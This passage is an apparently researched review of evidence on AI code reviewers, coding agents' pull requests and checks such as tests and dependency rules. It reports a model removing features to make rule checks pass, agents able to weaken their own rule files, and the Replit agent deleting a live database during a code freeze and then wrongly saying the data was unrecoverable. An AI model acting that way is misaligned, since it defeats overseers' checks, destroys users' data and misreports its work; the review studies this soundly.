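The experiments with human reviewers give little reason to rely on one person to review every line of a change. How much line-by-line review people can safely skip depends on what tests and AI reviewers miss.

### Planted defects and past bugs

Researchers can test an AI reviewer by planting defects in working code and counting how many it reports. They know what is wrong with the code and can choose the level of the defects, for example by planting ten violations of architecture rules. But they also choose how hard the defects are to find, and the results can't show how often such defects occur in practice.

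Other researchers test AI reviewers on real bugs. They have an AI reviewer search an old version of a program, then compare its findings with the bugs that the project's maintainers fixed later. These bugs had already got past the project's tests and human reviewers, so the share that the AI reviewer finds is close to what a team needs to estimate an escape rate. The list of bugs is incomplete, though, and a real bug that nobody has fixed yet counts as a false alarm. The code in the two such benchmarks described below also dates from before 2025, so people wrote most of it.

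### Searching whole projects for bugs

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025. With the help of language models, they went through the 13,254 changes made over the next 18 months and listed 2,457 bugs that existed at the start and that maintainers later fixed. They checked 100 of these by hand and rejected 12. The projects' nearly 63,000 passing tests had missed every bug on the list.

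A coding agent that had to search a whole project in one session reported only a handful of bugs and found less than 1% of the list. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into small groups of files and gave each group its own session, which raised the share about tenfold. They tested ten models this way, some at several levels of reasoning effort. These are five of the runs, or averages of runs:

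| Model and reasoning effort | Share of listed bugs found | Share of findings on the list | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | 8.1% | 5,019 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | 6.5% | 2,027 | $8 |

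GPT-5.6 Sol found 20.8% of the items on the list, the most of any model. Stronger models and more reasoning mostly produced more findings, but the share of those findings that were on the list hardly changed.

Most of the other findings were real bugs too. A panel of language models, which had to demonstrate each bug with a working example, judged about 85% of a sample valid. The rate ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The panel may have accepted slightly too many findings. One of the researchers, who graded 180 of them without seeing the panel's verdicts, confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43.

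The agents and the maintainers tended to find different types of bug:

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled boundary value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Faulty pattern for matching text | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| No branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
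| Advertised feature that does nothing | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Wrong description of a public function's data types | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The shop's "fewer than 30 days" belongs in the first row. Refund code that handles card payments but omits gift vouchers, which the shop also accepts, belongs in the fourth. The table's figures are shares of what each side found, not detection rates, so they don't by themselves justify leaving lines to AI reviewers and having people look for omissions. An average run reported 400 missing branches, nearly as many as the 439 that maintainers fixed, but these made up a small share of the agents' findings because the agents reported so much else. The shortfall is clearer for lookup tables, with 38 findings against 124 fixes.

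Paina and colleagues suggest that people find bugs by using the software, so they notice crashes and behavior that contradicts the documentation, whereas agents mostly read the code and notice faulty logic with subtle effects. This explanation fits the conditions under which the bugs appear. Bugs that show up only in a particular environment, such as one version of a library, made up 10.8% of the maintainers' fixes and 4.7% of the agents' findings. Bugs that somebody has to see on the screen or trigger by using the program made up 3.8% of the fixes and 0.7% of the findings.

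Maintainers fix what users complain about and what they have time for, so a list of their fixes doesn't measure harm. A subtle fault like the shop's discount error could stay off such a list for a long time. Paina and colleagues argue that the list reflects maintainers' priorities, because if maintainers only lacked time, the bugs they left alone would be of the same types as those they fixed. But the types would also differ if maintainers didn't notice the subtle bugs, so the argument is weak evidence that those bugs matter less.

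A second AI reviewer adds less than its own detection rate suggests, because different models tend to find the same bugs. Another model found a bug on the list 87% of the time when all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had found it, and 5% of the time when none had.

### Reviewing one pull request at a time

Reviewers usually see a single change, not a whole project. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects and their fixes. They traced the lines each fix changed back to the pull request that introduced them. They kept a defect only if it came from a single pull request and a language model judged that more careful review might have prevented it. In one such defect, the web framework Django cut punctuation off the end of a web address in the wrong place if the address contained special characters.

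They tested AI reviewers on 174 of these defects. Each reviewer read the pull request's description and diff but could not run the code. Some wrote a single review, and others also criticised and revised theirs. The best two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with revision, each found about a third of the defects. The commercial product Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although language models that judged its comments considered 78% of them useful.

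| Group of defects | Number | GPT-5.2 with revision | GPT-5-mini with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category: structural | 144 | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| Category: interface, integration and system | 19 | 29.8% | 36.8% |
| Category: requirements and features | 7 | 0% | 14.3% |
| Severity: low | 13 | 25.6% | 30.8% |
| Severity: medium | 105 | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| Severity: high | 56 | 45.8% | 48.8% |

The categories follow Beizer, so "structural" means faulty logic inside a routine, not architecture. The benchmark offers no clear evidence that AI reviewers are worse at interfaces. For GPT-5.2, the first two rows differ by about one defect, and for GPT-5-mini the difference is reversed. The four data and memory defects are too few to support a conclusion, and the seven requirements defects are hardly enough either.

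Both models found nearly half of the high-severity defects, well above their rate for the rest. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to leave code to AI reviewers, but each model still missed more than half of the high-severity defects. Many of these defects were also low-level. Only 30 of the 174 defects are not structural, so at least 26 of the 56 high-severity ones must be structural. This counts against the idea that serious harm comes almost entirely from the specification, architecture and interfaces.

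The labels are weak evidence for anything beyond that. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned each bug's category and severity from the problem report and the fix, and nobody measured the damage the bugs caused. The selection also favours logic faults, because a reader of the diff often could not have known about a missing requirement. The bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the detection rates too high.

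Figures for useful comments are less reliable than detection rates. The March version of *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) reported that revision raised GPT-5.2's detection rate from 27% to 33% but cut its share of useful comments from 84% to 66%. In the November version, which used three judging models instead of one, the share of useful comments rose slightly with revision. The share of GPT-5-mini's revised comments rated useful ranged from 42% to 98%, depending on the judging model.

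### Broken project rules

Neither benchmark can show much about architecture. Wynter (2026) tested it in *Fixed or Deleted?* by planting 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects and leaving another five correct. Three Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the large Fable 5.1, had to find and repair any defects in each pull request, five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker whose settings included each project's rules. Each finding gave the defect's location and the goal of the repair, but no code. Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure.

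The cells in this table show the number of runs in which the model repaired everything, first alone and then with the checker's findings.

| Class of defect | Example | Runs | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | A renamed function that other code still calls by its old name | 15 | 15 → 11 | 15 → 15 | 14 → 15 |
| Project convention | Messages printed to the console from service code | 40 | 11 → 38 | 20 → 40 | 21 → 40 |
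| Architecture or process rule | A module in the data layer that imports a web route | 45 | 5 → 35 | 19 → 41 | 13 → 45 |
| Two or three defects of different classes | | 25 | 4 → 23 | 5 → 22 | 8 → 25 |

Wynter later excluded repairs that did not compile or that quietly dropped the new feature. By that stricter count, Haiku succeeded in 26% of all runs without the checker's findings and 69% with them. Sonnet's rate rose from 46% to 90%, and Fable's from 45% to 93%.

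All three models did well without help when the defect was visible in the code itself, and much worse when they had to know a project rule. Adding a general review from GitHub Copilot, in its default settings, made no significant difference to the repair rate of either model that Wynter tried it with. The comparison with CodeAssure isn't quite even, because its workflow had different instructions and allowed a second attempt. CodeAssure's settings also covered the types of rule that Wynter planted, so its success shows the value of writing rules down but doesn't measure how many unknown problems it would find.

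Fable repaired violations of architecture and process rules in 13 of the 45 runs. In another 24, it removed the violation by deleting a file that the pull request had added, which also removed the new feature. These deletions don't prove that Fable had recognised the rule, since it also deleted features in five of 25 runs on correct pull requests. Anyone who checks only that the rule now holds would approve such a deletion. CodeAssure normally reports deleted files as well. Fable removed features in 17 of 125 runs with that report switched off, and in none with it on.

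Haiku did worse on visible defects with the checker because of a single pull request. A change in that pull request had broken four calls to one function, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired that call and stopped. Without the checker, it had repaired the defect in every run. The developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues similarly stayed close to the lines GPT-4 had flagged.

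Many teams record their design choices, and the reasons for them, in short prose documents called architectural decision records. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, had language models compare 980 such records from 109 projects with pieces of the projects' code. The best models were right in more than 90% of the cases that experts checked by hand. They did well when the code showed whether the team had followed the decision, and worse when that depended on deployment settings, on interactions between modules, or on what people in the organisation knew. The models had only 8 to 15 billion parameters, so larger ones may well do better, but even a larger model can't check a decision against deployment settings it isn't given.

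### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Some rules are so familiar within an industry that teams don't think to write them down. Zietsman tested these in three experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug per function. AI reviewers examined each function five times. For comparison, Zietsman wrote scenario tests, which describe a situation and the required result in plain language that a machine can run. The scenario tests caught every bug.

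The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages, and Claude always found them. The second used bugs that broke conventions from fields such as insurance, tax and aviation. At first, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comments. After Zietsman removed these comments, Claude found three of the bugs in every run, another in four of five runs, and one never. In the bug it never found, the code used linear interpolation to estimate an interest rate where the bond market uses logarithms.

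The third experiment compared four AI reviewers on new conventions. The table shows in how many of five runs each reviewer found the bug.

| Convention that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Start of the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
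| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hospital codes allowed as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft bug swapped the two reserve times, so jets needed 45 minutes of reserve fuel instead of 30. Claude missed the swap and, in all five runs, presented the wrong values as the official rule. Detection could depend on small clues in the code. Amazon Q found the gas bug every time until Zietsman deleted an unused line that hinted at the answer.

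Fifteen functions are a small sample, and running each one five times adds little. Zietsman wrote each scenario test to expose a known bug, so a perfect score was expected. A team that writes such tests in advance will overlook some cases. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it should be worse for a company's private rules, such as the shop's discount policy, which no model can have learned from public text.

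Most of these bugs are wrong in a single line, but only someone who knows the convention can tell. Once somebody has written the convention down, a test or an AI reviewer can check the line. Zietsman also sorts defects by whether an executable specification could catch them:

| Class of defect | Example from the shop | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the specification, but somebody could have | A return on day 30 | More scenario tests |
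| There are too many combinations to write down | Every mix of discount, voucher and currency | Tools that generate many test inputs |
| The defect depends on the running system | Slow replies from the bank at busy times | Monitoring during use |
| The code has the wrong structure | Refunds that bypass the payments part | Dependency rules, and AI review where no rule exists |
| The specification is wrong | "Refund the price of the item" | Trials with real users |

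Zietsman says nobody has tested this classification against real defects. The classification also divides the work differently from the proposal to review at a higher level. Zietsman would use AI reviewers mainly for architecture, where they advise and a person decides, and would leave checking the code's behaviour to tests. Wynter's results give some support to both views. Models working alone repaired fewer than half of the broken architecture rules, but Sonnet and Fable each got rid of about four in five, if we count those removed by deleting a feature.

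### What compilers, tests and dependency rules cover

Most projects already have checks that give the same answer every time. Compilers and type checkers inspect code without running it, while tests run it on chosen inputs. Contract tests check that two parts of a system agree on the requests they exchange, and dependency rules restrict which parts may use which others.

| Level | Check | Caught in the shop | Missed in the shop |
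|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Compiler, type checker, tests | A date where an amount belongs | "Fewer than 30 days", unless a test tries day 30 |
| Interface | Type checker, contract tests | A refund request with no amount | A repeated request that counts as a new refund, unless the contract covers repeats |
| Architecture | Dependency rules | Orders code that uses the bank's service directly | A detour that no rule forbids |
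| Specification | Scenario tests | Code that refunds €100 where the scenario says €60 | A discount rule that nobody wrote |

Without project-specific rules, nine free static analysis tools together found eight of the 31 defects Wynter planted. The compiler and static analyser for the Rust language found six of those eight, out of ten defects planted in Rust code. Three of the six were forbidden dependencies that happened to form a loop, which Rust does not allow.

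Adding a rule can take very little work. ArchUnit, one of the tools that Zietsman names, lets a Java team write the shop's rule about the bank as an ordinary test:

```java
classes().that().resideInAPackage("..bank..")
    .should().onlyHaveDependentClassesThat()
    .resideInAnyPackage("..payments..", "..bank..");
```

One rule allows only the payments part, and the bank code itself, to use the code that contacts the bank, and a test enforces it. If an agent's refund feature calls the bank from the orders part, the test fails, and CI can block the change before anyone reads it. But the test would pass if an agent wrote its own connection to the bank instead of using the existing code. An agent that can edit the rule can also weaken it, so Wynter made the rule files read-only.

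### What is left for people

AI reviewers don't yet catch enough for people to stop reading code altogether. Suppose tests miss a fifth of line-level faults and an AI reviewer finds a third of those, about the best rate in CR-Bench-v2. In the first example of the one-hour review model, the best split would then be about 36 minutes on the specification and 24 on the lines of code, instead of 50 and 10. Nobody can read a large change carefully in 24 minutes, so that time should go to the lines that move money, check passwords or delete data.

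People are harder to replace when the necessary knowledge isn't in the code or any document. For example, they know the shop gives discounts, the bank sometimes replies late, and refunds have to appear in the books. A reviewer who notices the discount fault in a diff prevents it only in that change. If the reviewer also adds a scenario test in which a customer who paid €60 gets €60 back, the test will catch the same fault in every later change.

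Edits to tests, contracts and dependency rules are therefore among the most important lines for a person to read. If an agent removes the €60 scenario because it fails, it has changed what the shop promises its customers, and every remaining check may still pass. Deleted features need the same attention. For example, after an agent repairs a rule violation, somebody should check that customers can still get a refund.

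## What is wrong with the changes coding agents submit

How a reviewer should divide an hour depends partly on how many faults agents introduce at each level (*n* in the model). The largest public record of agents' work is on GitHub, where maintainers merge or reject agents' pull requests and sometimes explain why.

### Which agents and dates the data cover

Most studies of these pull requests use AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues compiled. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests that OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code created between 1 January and 1 August 2025. The models behind them are therefore well over a year old.

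*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 of these pull requests that went to projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Codex wrote 65% of them. Maintainers merged 71% overall, but the rate was 84% for documentation changes, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Each additional failed CI check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

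Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 43% of Copilot's, but this doesn't show that Codex wrote better code. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) points out that Copilot submits its work from its own account, while Codex's work appears under the account of the developer who used it, often a member of the project. That developer may have corrected the code or thrown away a bad attempt before anyone else saw it.

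### Reasons for rejection, sorted by level

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests and classified all but 38 by hand; those 38 were no longer accessible. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of the pull requests. Another 142 duplicated other work, 99 failed the build or the tests, 24 added features the maintainers did not want, and 19 were incorrect.

The table compares three similar studies and regroups their categories by level. A dash means the study had no such category. Nakashima and colleagues sampled 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from people. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers only bug fixes and leaves out Codex. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses its own sample of Claude Code's pull requests from February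 to April 2025.

| Reason for rejection | Ehsani | Abujadallah (bug fixes) | Watanabe (Claude Code) | Nakashima (agents) | Nakashima (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear reason visible | 228 | 151 | 60 | 384 | 68 |
| Process, such as duplicates, inactivity and experiments | 161 | 101 | 26 | 139 | 31 |
| Specification: unwanted, unimportant or misunderstood | 40 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Architecture and design: poor design or wrong approach | – | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
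| Incorrect, incomplete or breaks something, level unclear | 34 | 20 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Failed build or tests, level unclear | 99 | 21 | – | – | – |
| Total | 562 | 306 | 92 | 545 | 109 |

The first row has the largest value in every column. Maintainers probably give some reasons more readily than others, since they can point out a duplicate with one link, while explaining what is wrong with a design can take an hour. Bad designs may therefore be more common among the unexplained rejections than among the explained ones.

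The studies also differ on the rejections they could explain. In the first two columns, faulty code and failed tests outnumber specification and design problems by about three to one. In Watanabe's study and in Nakashima's sample of agents, specification and design problems are more common. Differences between agents are unlikely to explain this, because three of the four studies use the same dataset. Ehsani and Abujadallah treated a failed build or test as a reason for rejection, while Watanabe and Nakashima mostly relied on what people had written. A test can also fail because the agent misunderstood the requirement, so even the 99 failures in Ehsani's sample are weak evidence of the level at which the problems arose.

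The categories are loose. Ehsani and colleagues give a maintainer's comment, "This is a LOT to review", as an example of an unwanted feature, but the comment is a complaint about size. Abujadallah and colleagues list one rejection under "architecture", but a change in the project's architecture had made the fix obsolete, so the table counts it under process. None of the four studies has a separate category for interfaces.

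Only two of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests clearly aimed at the wrong goal. One was technically correct but did not address the performance problems that mattered to the maintainers. The other proposed large changes whose benefit was too small under the project's written policy. Reading the code more carefully would not have made either one acceptable, but a short conversation before the agent started might have.

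Nakashima's comparison of agents with people does not support the idea that agents are especially prone to bad design. Reviewers cited poor design in five of the 545 agent rejections and six of the 109 human ones. Among explained rejections, the share is still lower for agents, at 3% compared with 15% for people. But people may get tasks that involve more design, and reviewers may be more willing to discuss design with a colleague than with an agent. Nakashima and colleagues warn that these groups are too small for strong claims.

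In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined whether the agent had clearly failed in 353 rejected pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. It had in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected for process reasons, and 33.1% had no visible reason, even though the researchers had tried to exclude pull requests without human comments. They treated failed checks and comments that the change did not work as signs of failure, so a working feature that nobody wanted would not count as a clear failure.

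### Why rejections cannot measure harm

A rejected change never reaches users, so its faults waste only computing and reviewers' time. The faults that can do harm are in the changes that maintainers merged, and a count of rejections leaves those out. If the shop's agent submitted the refund feature with the discount fault and a reviewer approved it, every study in the table would count it as a success.

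Rejection counts also reflect both how common a fault is and how easily reviewers notice it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents' changes contain 100 misleading names and 100 interface faults, and that reviewers object to 60 of the names and five of the interface faults. Rejection counts would make misleading names look 12 times as common, while 95 interface faults would reach users. The Chromium OS study, in which reviewers missed most access-control faults, suggests such a gap is realistic.

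Failed tests are the clearest case. They are common in Ehsani's sample, but an automatic check had already caught them, so their escape rate is zero and a human reviewer gains nothing by looking for them.

### Corrections before a merge

The corrections people make before merging a change are a little more informative, because these changes were about to reach users. Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged pull requests and found no visible feedback loop in 288 (79.1%), meaning that no reviewer asked for a revision that the agent then made, and no reviewer added code. In 28 cases the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer changed the code directly. The remaining 20 were unclear.

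When a change is merged without visible feedback, a reviewer may still have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or the developer may have worked with the agent in private to fix problems. How often this happens depends heavily on the agent. Codex had no visible feedback loop in 165 of 167 merges, while reviewers took part in 29 of Copilot's 49. When reviewers did step in, they mostly dealt with missing tests, CI settings and project conventions, not with the core of the feature.

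Watanabe and colleagues found more corrections because they counted every commit after the first, including the submitting developer's own. Of 475 merged Claude Code requests, 214 changed between submission and merge. People's own pull requests changed almost as often. The revisions to Claude Code's work fell into these groups, and one pull request could be in several:

| Type of revision | Share of the 214 revised requests |
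|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Restructuring of code | 27.1% |
| Style | 23.4% |
| Tests | 16.4% |

The bug fixes often concerned error handling. In one case, the agent's code reported a failed file operation as a warning and carried on. A later revision made the program stop, because the failure might have left it working with damaged data. Bad error handling also caused most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied in systems written by people. Watanabe's two detailed examples come from a single project, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they are a reason to check an agent's error handling. A reviewer can find that code quickly but has to know which errors the program can safely continue after.

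The restructuring often removed duplication. In one pull request, several parts of a program each had their own start-up code, and a revision moved it into one shared module. Users would have noticed no difference between the two versions on the day of the merge. Duplication causes harm later, when somebody corrects one copy and forgets the others.

### What reviewers know about the rest of the project

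Agents often create such duplicates because they haven't found the existing code. Farrag measured how often reviewers point out that code, using pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026. These pull requests include work by much newer agents than those in AIDev, and by a sixth agent, Google's Jules. A program searched 92,042 review comments on agents' changes for the names of files, functions and other items, then checked whether each item existed in the project before the change and was outside the changed code. One reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred to a function in a file the agent hadn't touched.

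The program found such references in 6.5% of the comments. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched by chance. The program missed about four in ten true references to outside code in comments on agents' changes, and about a fifth of the references it reported were wrong. The real share is therefore probably nearer 9%.

Reviewers of agents' pull requests mentioned code outside the change more often in larger projects. The odds rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, with most of the rise between small and medium-sized projects. Comments on people's pull requests in the same projects followed nearly the same pattern, and Farrag found no reliable difference between agents and people. The odds may rise with project size because a larger project contains more code to mention.

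These comments are evidence that reviewers use knowledge of the whole system, which a diff does not contain. They are weaker evidence that only people can supply that knowledge, because project members were no more likely than outsiders to name existing code, and an AI reviewer that can search the project could also find a function such as `rootedParentOf`.

Farrag also summarises studies of the content of review comments. Haider and Zimmermann found that comments on agents' changes were most often about functional correctness, ahead of restructuring, documentation and style. In older studies of human code, reviewers mostly dealt with evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or change. Agents' code may therefore contain more functional faults than people's, but Haider and Zimmermann did not compare the two. Huang and colleagues found that agents working on one Python project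 often ignored chances to reuse existing code. Reviewers still reacted more neutrally or positively to the agents' changes than to people's, so a friendly review is poor evidence that a change fits the system.

### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving agents fixed tasks and having experts grade every result, including those that look successful. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark behind CR-Bench-v2. A model passes a SWE-bench task if its change passes the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest whether they would merge changes that passed these tests.

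In a METR study, project maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much reviewers' standards vary, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

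The maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

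The functional errors matter most here because the tests missed them, which is evidence against relying on tests alone to check behaviour, at least when the tests are as thin as those for a typical open-source fix. The tests rarely rejected valid changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

METR's categories do not show whether a reviewer should have looked at the specification or at the lines of code. A change may fail to solve the problem because the agent misread the problem report or because it wrote a wrong comparison in the code. The human fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so these tasks provide little evidence about architecture. The maintainers also worked without CI, and the models had no chance to respond to criticism. METR thinks better instructions could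 remove many of the quality problems.

### FrontierCode's criteria for a mergeable change

Cognition, the company that sells Devin, has built a benchmark around the same question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, with over 40 hours of work per task. For each task, a maintainer set out in advance the criteria for an acceptable change. Some criteria, such as correct behaviour, are blockers, and a change that fails one scores zero. Others, such as readability, only raise or lower the score.

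Several of the checks would be useful in ordinary review. One runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before and after a change doesn't show that the change works. But this check can't reveal that the agent misunderstood the requirement. If the shop's agent wrote a test confirming that the shop refuses returns on day 30, the test would fail on the old code, which had no refund feature, so the check would accept it. Another check limits which files an agent may touch and how much it may add. A language model judges conventions and design.

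One task shows the kind of fault that tests miss. The agent had to create a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later redirected warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. The agent had assumed that `LOG_WARNING` would always write to the error output. This is a fault at an interface, although a reviewer would have to read a few lines of code to see it.

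Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements an agent could infer from the instructions and the existing code. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. In the shop, that would mean correcting the 30-day rule in the phone app as well as on the website. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, and its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 132 tasks.

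| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These scores are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge, because an attempt that clears every blocker can still score less than 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The scores also don't measure harm, since a blocker can concern an unnecessary edit as well as a security hole.

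Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful descriptions, and it deliberately gives them short ones. Agents therefore lose many points for failing to infer something nobody told them. This supports checking the specification before the agent starts, because the agent doesn't have to guess a requirement that a maintainer has written down. It is a weaker argument for skipping review of the code, because nobody thinks to write down that a parallel part of the program contains the same bug until somebody has found it there.

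### Vendors' claims about design flaws

People often summarize the evidence as showing that AI-written code has fewer syntax errors but more design flaws. This claim comes largely from the security company Apiiro, which reported in *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) that syntax errors had fallen by 76% and logic bugs by 60% in code written with AI, while design flaws had risen by 153% and ways for attackers to gain extra privileges by 322%. If that were true in general, it would be a strong argument for reviewing at a high level.

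Apiiro got these figures by running its own scanner on tens of thousands of repositories at large companies. A scanner finds patterns that its makers associate with bad design, and nobody outside the company can check how many of the findings were real flaws. Percentage changes also don't show the starting counts. If a program had 100 syntax errors and four design flaws, the changes Apiiro reports would leave it with 24 syntax errors and about ten design flaws. A compiler or an ordinary test run catches nearly all syntax errors, so having fewer of them barely affects what people should review.

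CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and sponsored the LeadDev survey, compared 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 that appeared to be by people alone in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). It found 10.8 problems per request in the first group and 6.5 in the second. Readability problems were more than three times as common with AI. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common, whereas Apiiro's data show logic bugs falling.

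CodeRabbit counted the problems its own AI reviewer reported, so its figures include false alarms and leave out whatever the reviewer missed. In CR-Bench-v2, the best AI reviewers missed about two thirds of the defects. The AI-written pull requests may also have been larger than the human-written ones or have involved different tasks. Both companies sell tools for the problem they describe, and neither company's figures are a sound basis for deciding which level people should review.

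### Following the code after a merge

The best evidence would come from following agents' code after it is merged and recording which faults caused bug reports, reverts or outages. Little such evidence exists so far. Chen and Stratton's counts of bug reports, for example, do not show which level of abstraction the bugs came from.

Research on gradual decay is slightly more advanced. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters developed faster only for a while, but their code stayed more complex and kept triggering more static analysis warnings. These are signs of evolvability defects, which users may notice only through slower development. Farrag cites Larsen and Moghaddam, who studied Java projects that adopted agents and warn that measuring architectural problems per line of code can mislead. If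 agents make a system much larger, the rate can fall while the number of problems grows.

For CR-Bench-v2, Pereira and colleagues traced each bug fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug. Researchers could use the same method on agents' merged pull requests to count the faults that passed every check, then sort them by level of abstraction and by the damage they did. This would still miss the damage an agent does while it is working, such as deleting a live database, because no pull request contains the command.

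## Incidents in which coding agents did serious damage

In three well-known incidents, a coding agent deleted a company's live database while working on something else. Each affected customer published an account, so we can examine whether preventing the loss would have required a person to check the diff, the agent's plan, or its authority (what it could do while it worked).

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

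Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who start software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit. Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the project was also under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

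The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, but a rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also covers database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a post quoted by Dhaka Stream, he wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database".

Separate databases for development and live use would have prevented this deletion, because the agent's commands would have reached only test data. Whether two environments share a database is broadly a question of architecture, and someone could have answered it from the configuration without reading any of the app's code. Reviewing the diff could not have prevented the deletion, because the agent deleted the data by running a command. A clearer instruction would probably not have helped either, since the freeze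 was already about as clear as an instruction can be.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who teaches online courses at DataTalks.Club, describes the second incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He wanted to move a different, smaller website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and had Claude Code do much of the work with Terraform, which creates and deletes servers, databases and networks to match a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file and treats anything missing from that file as nonexistent.

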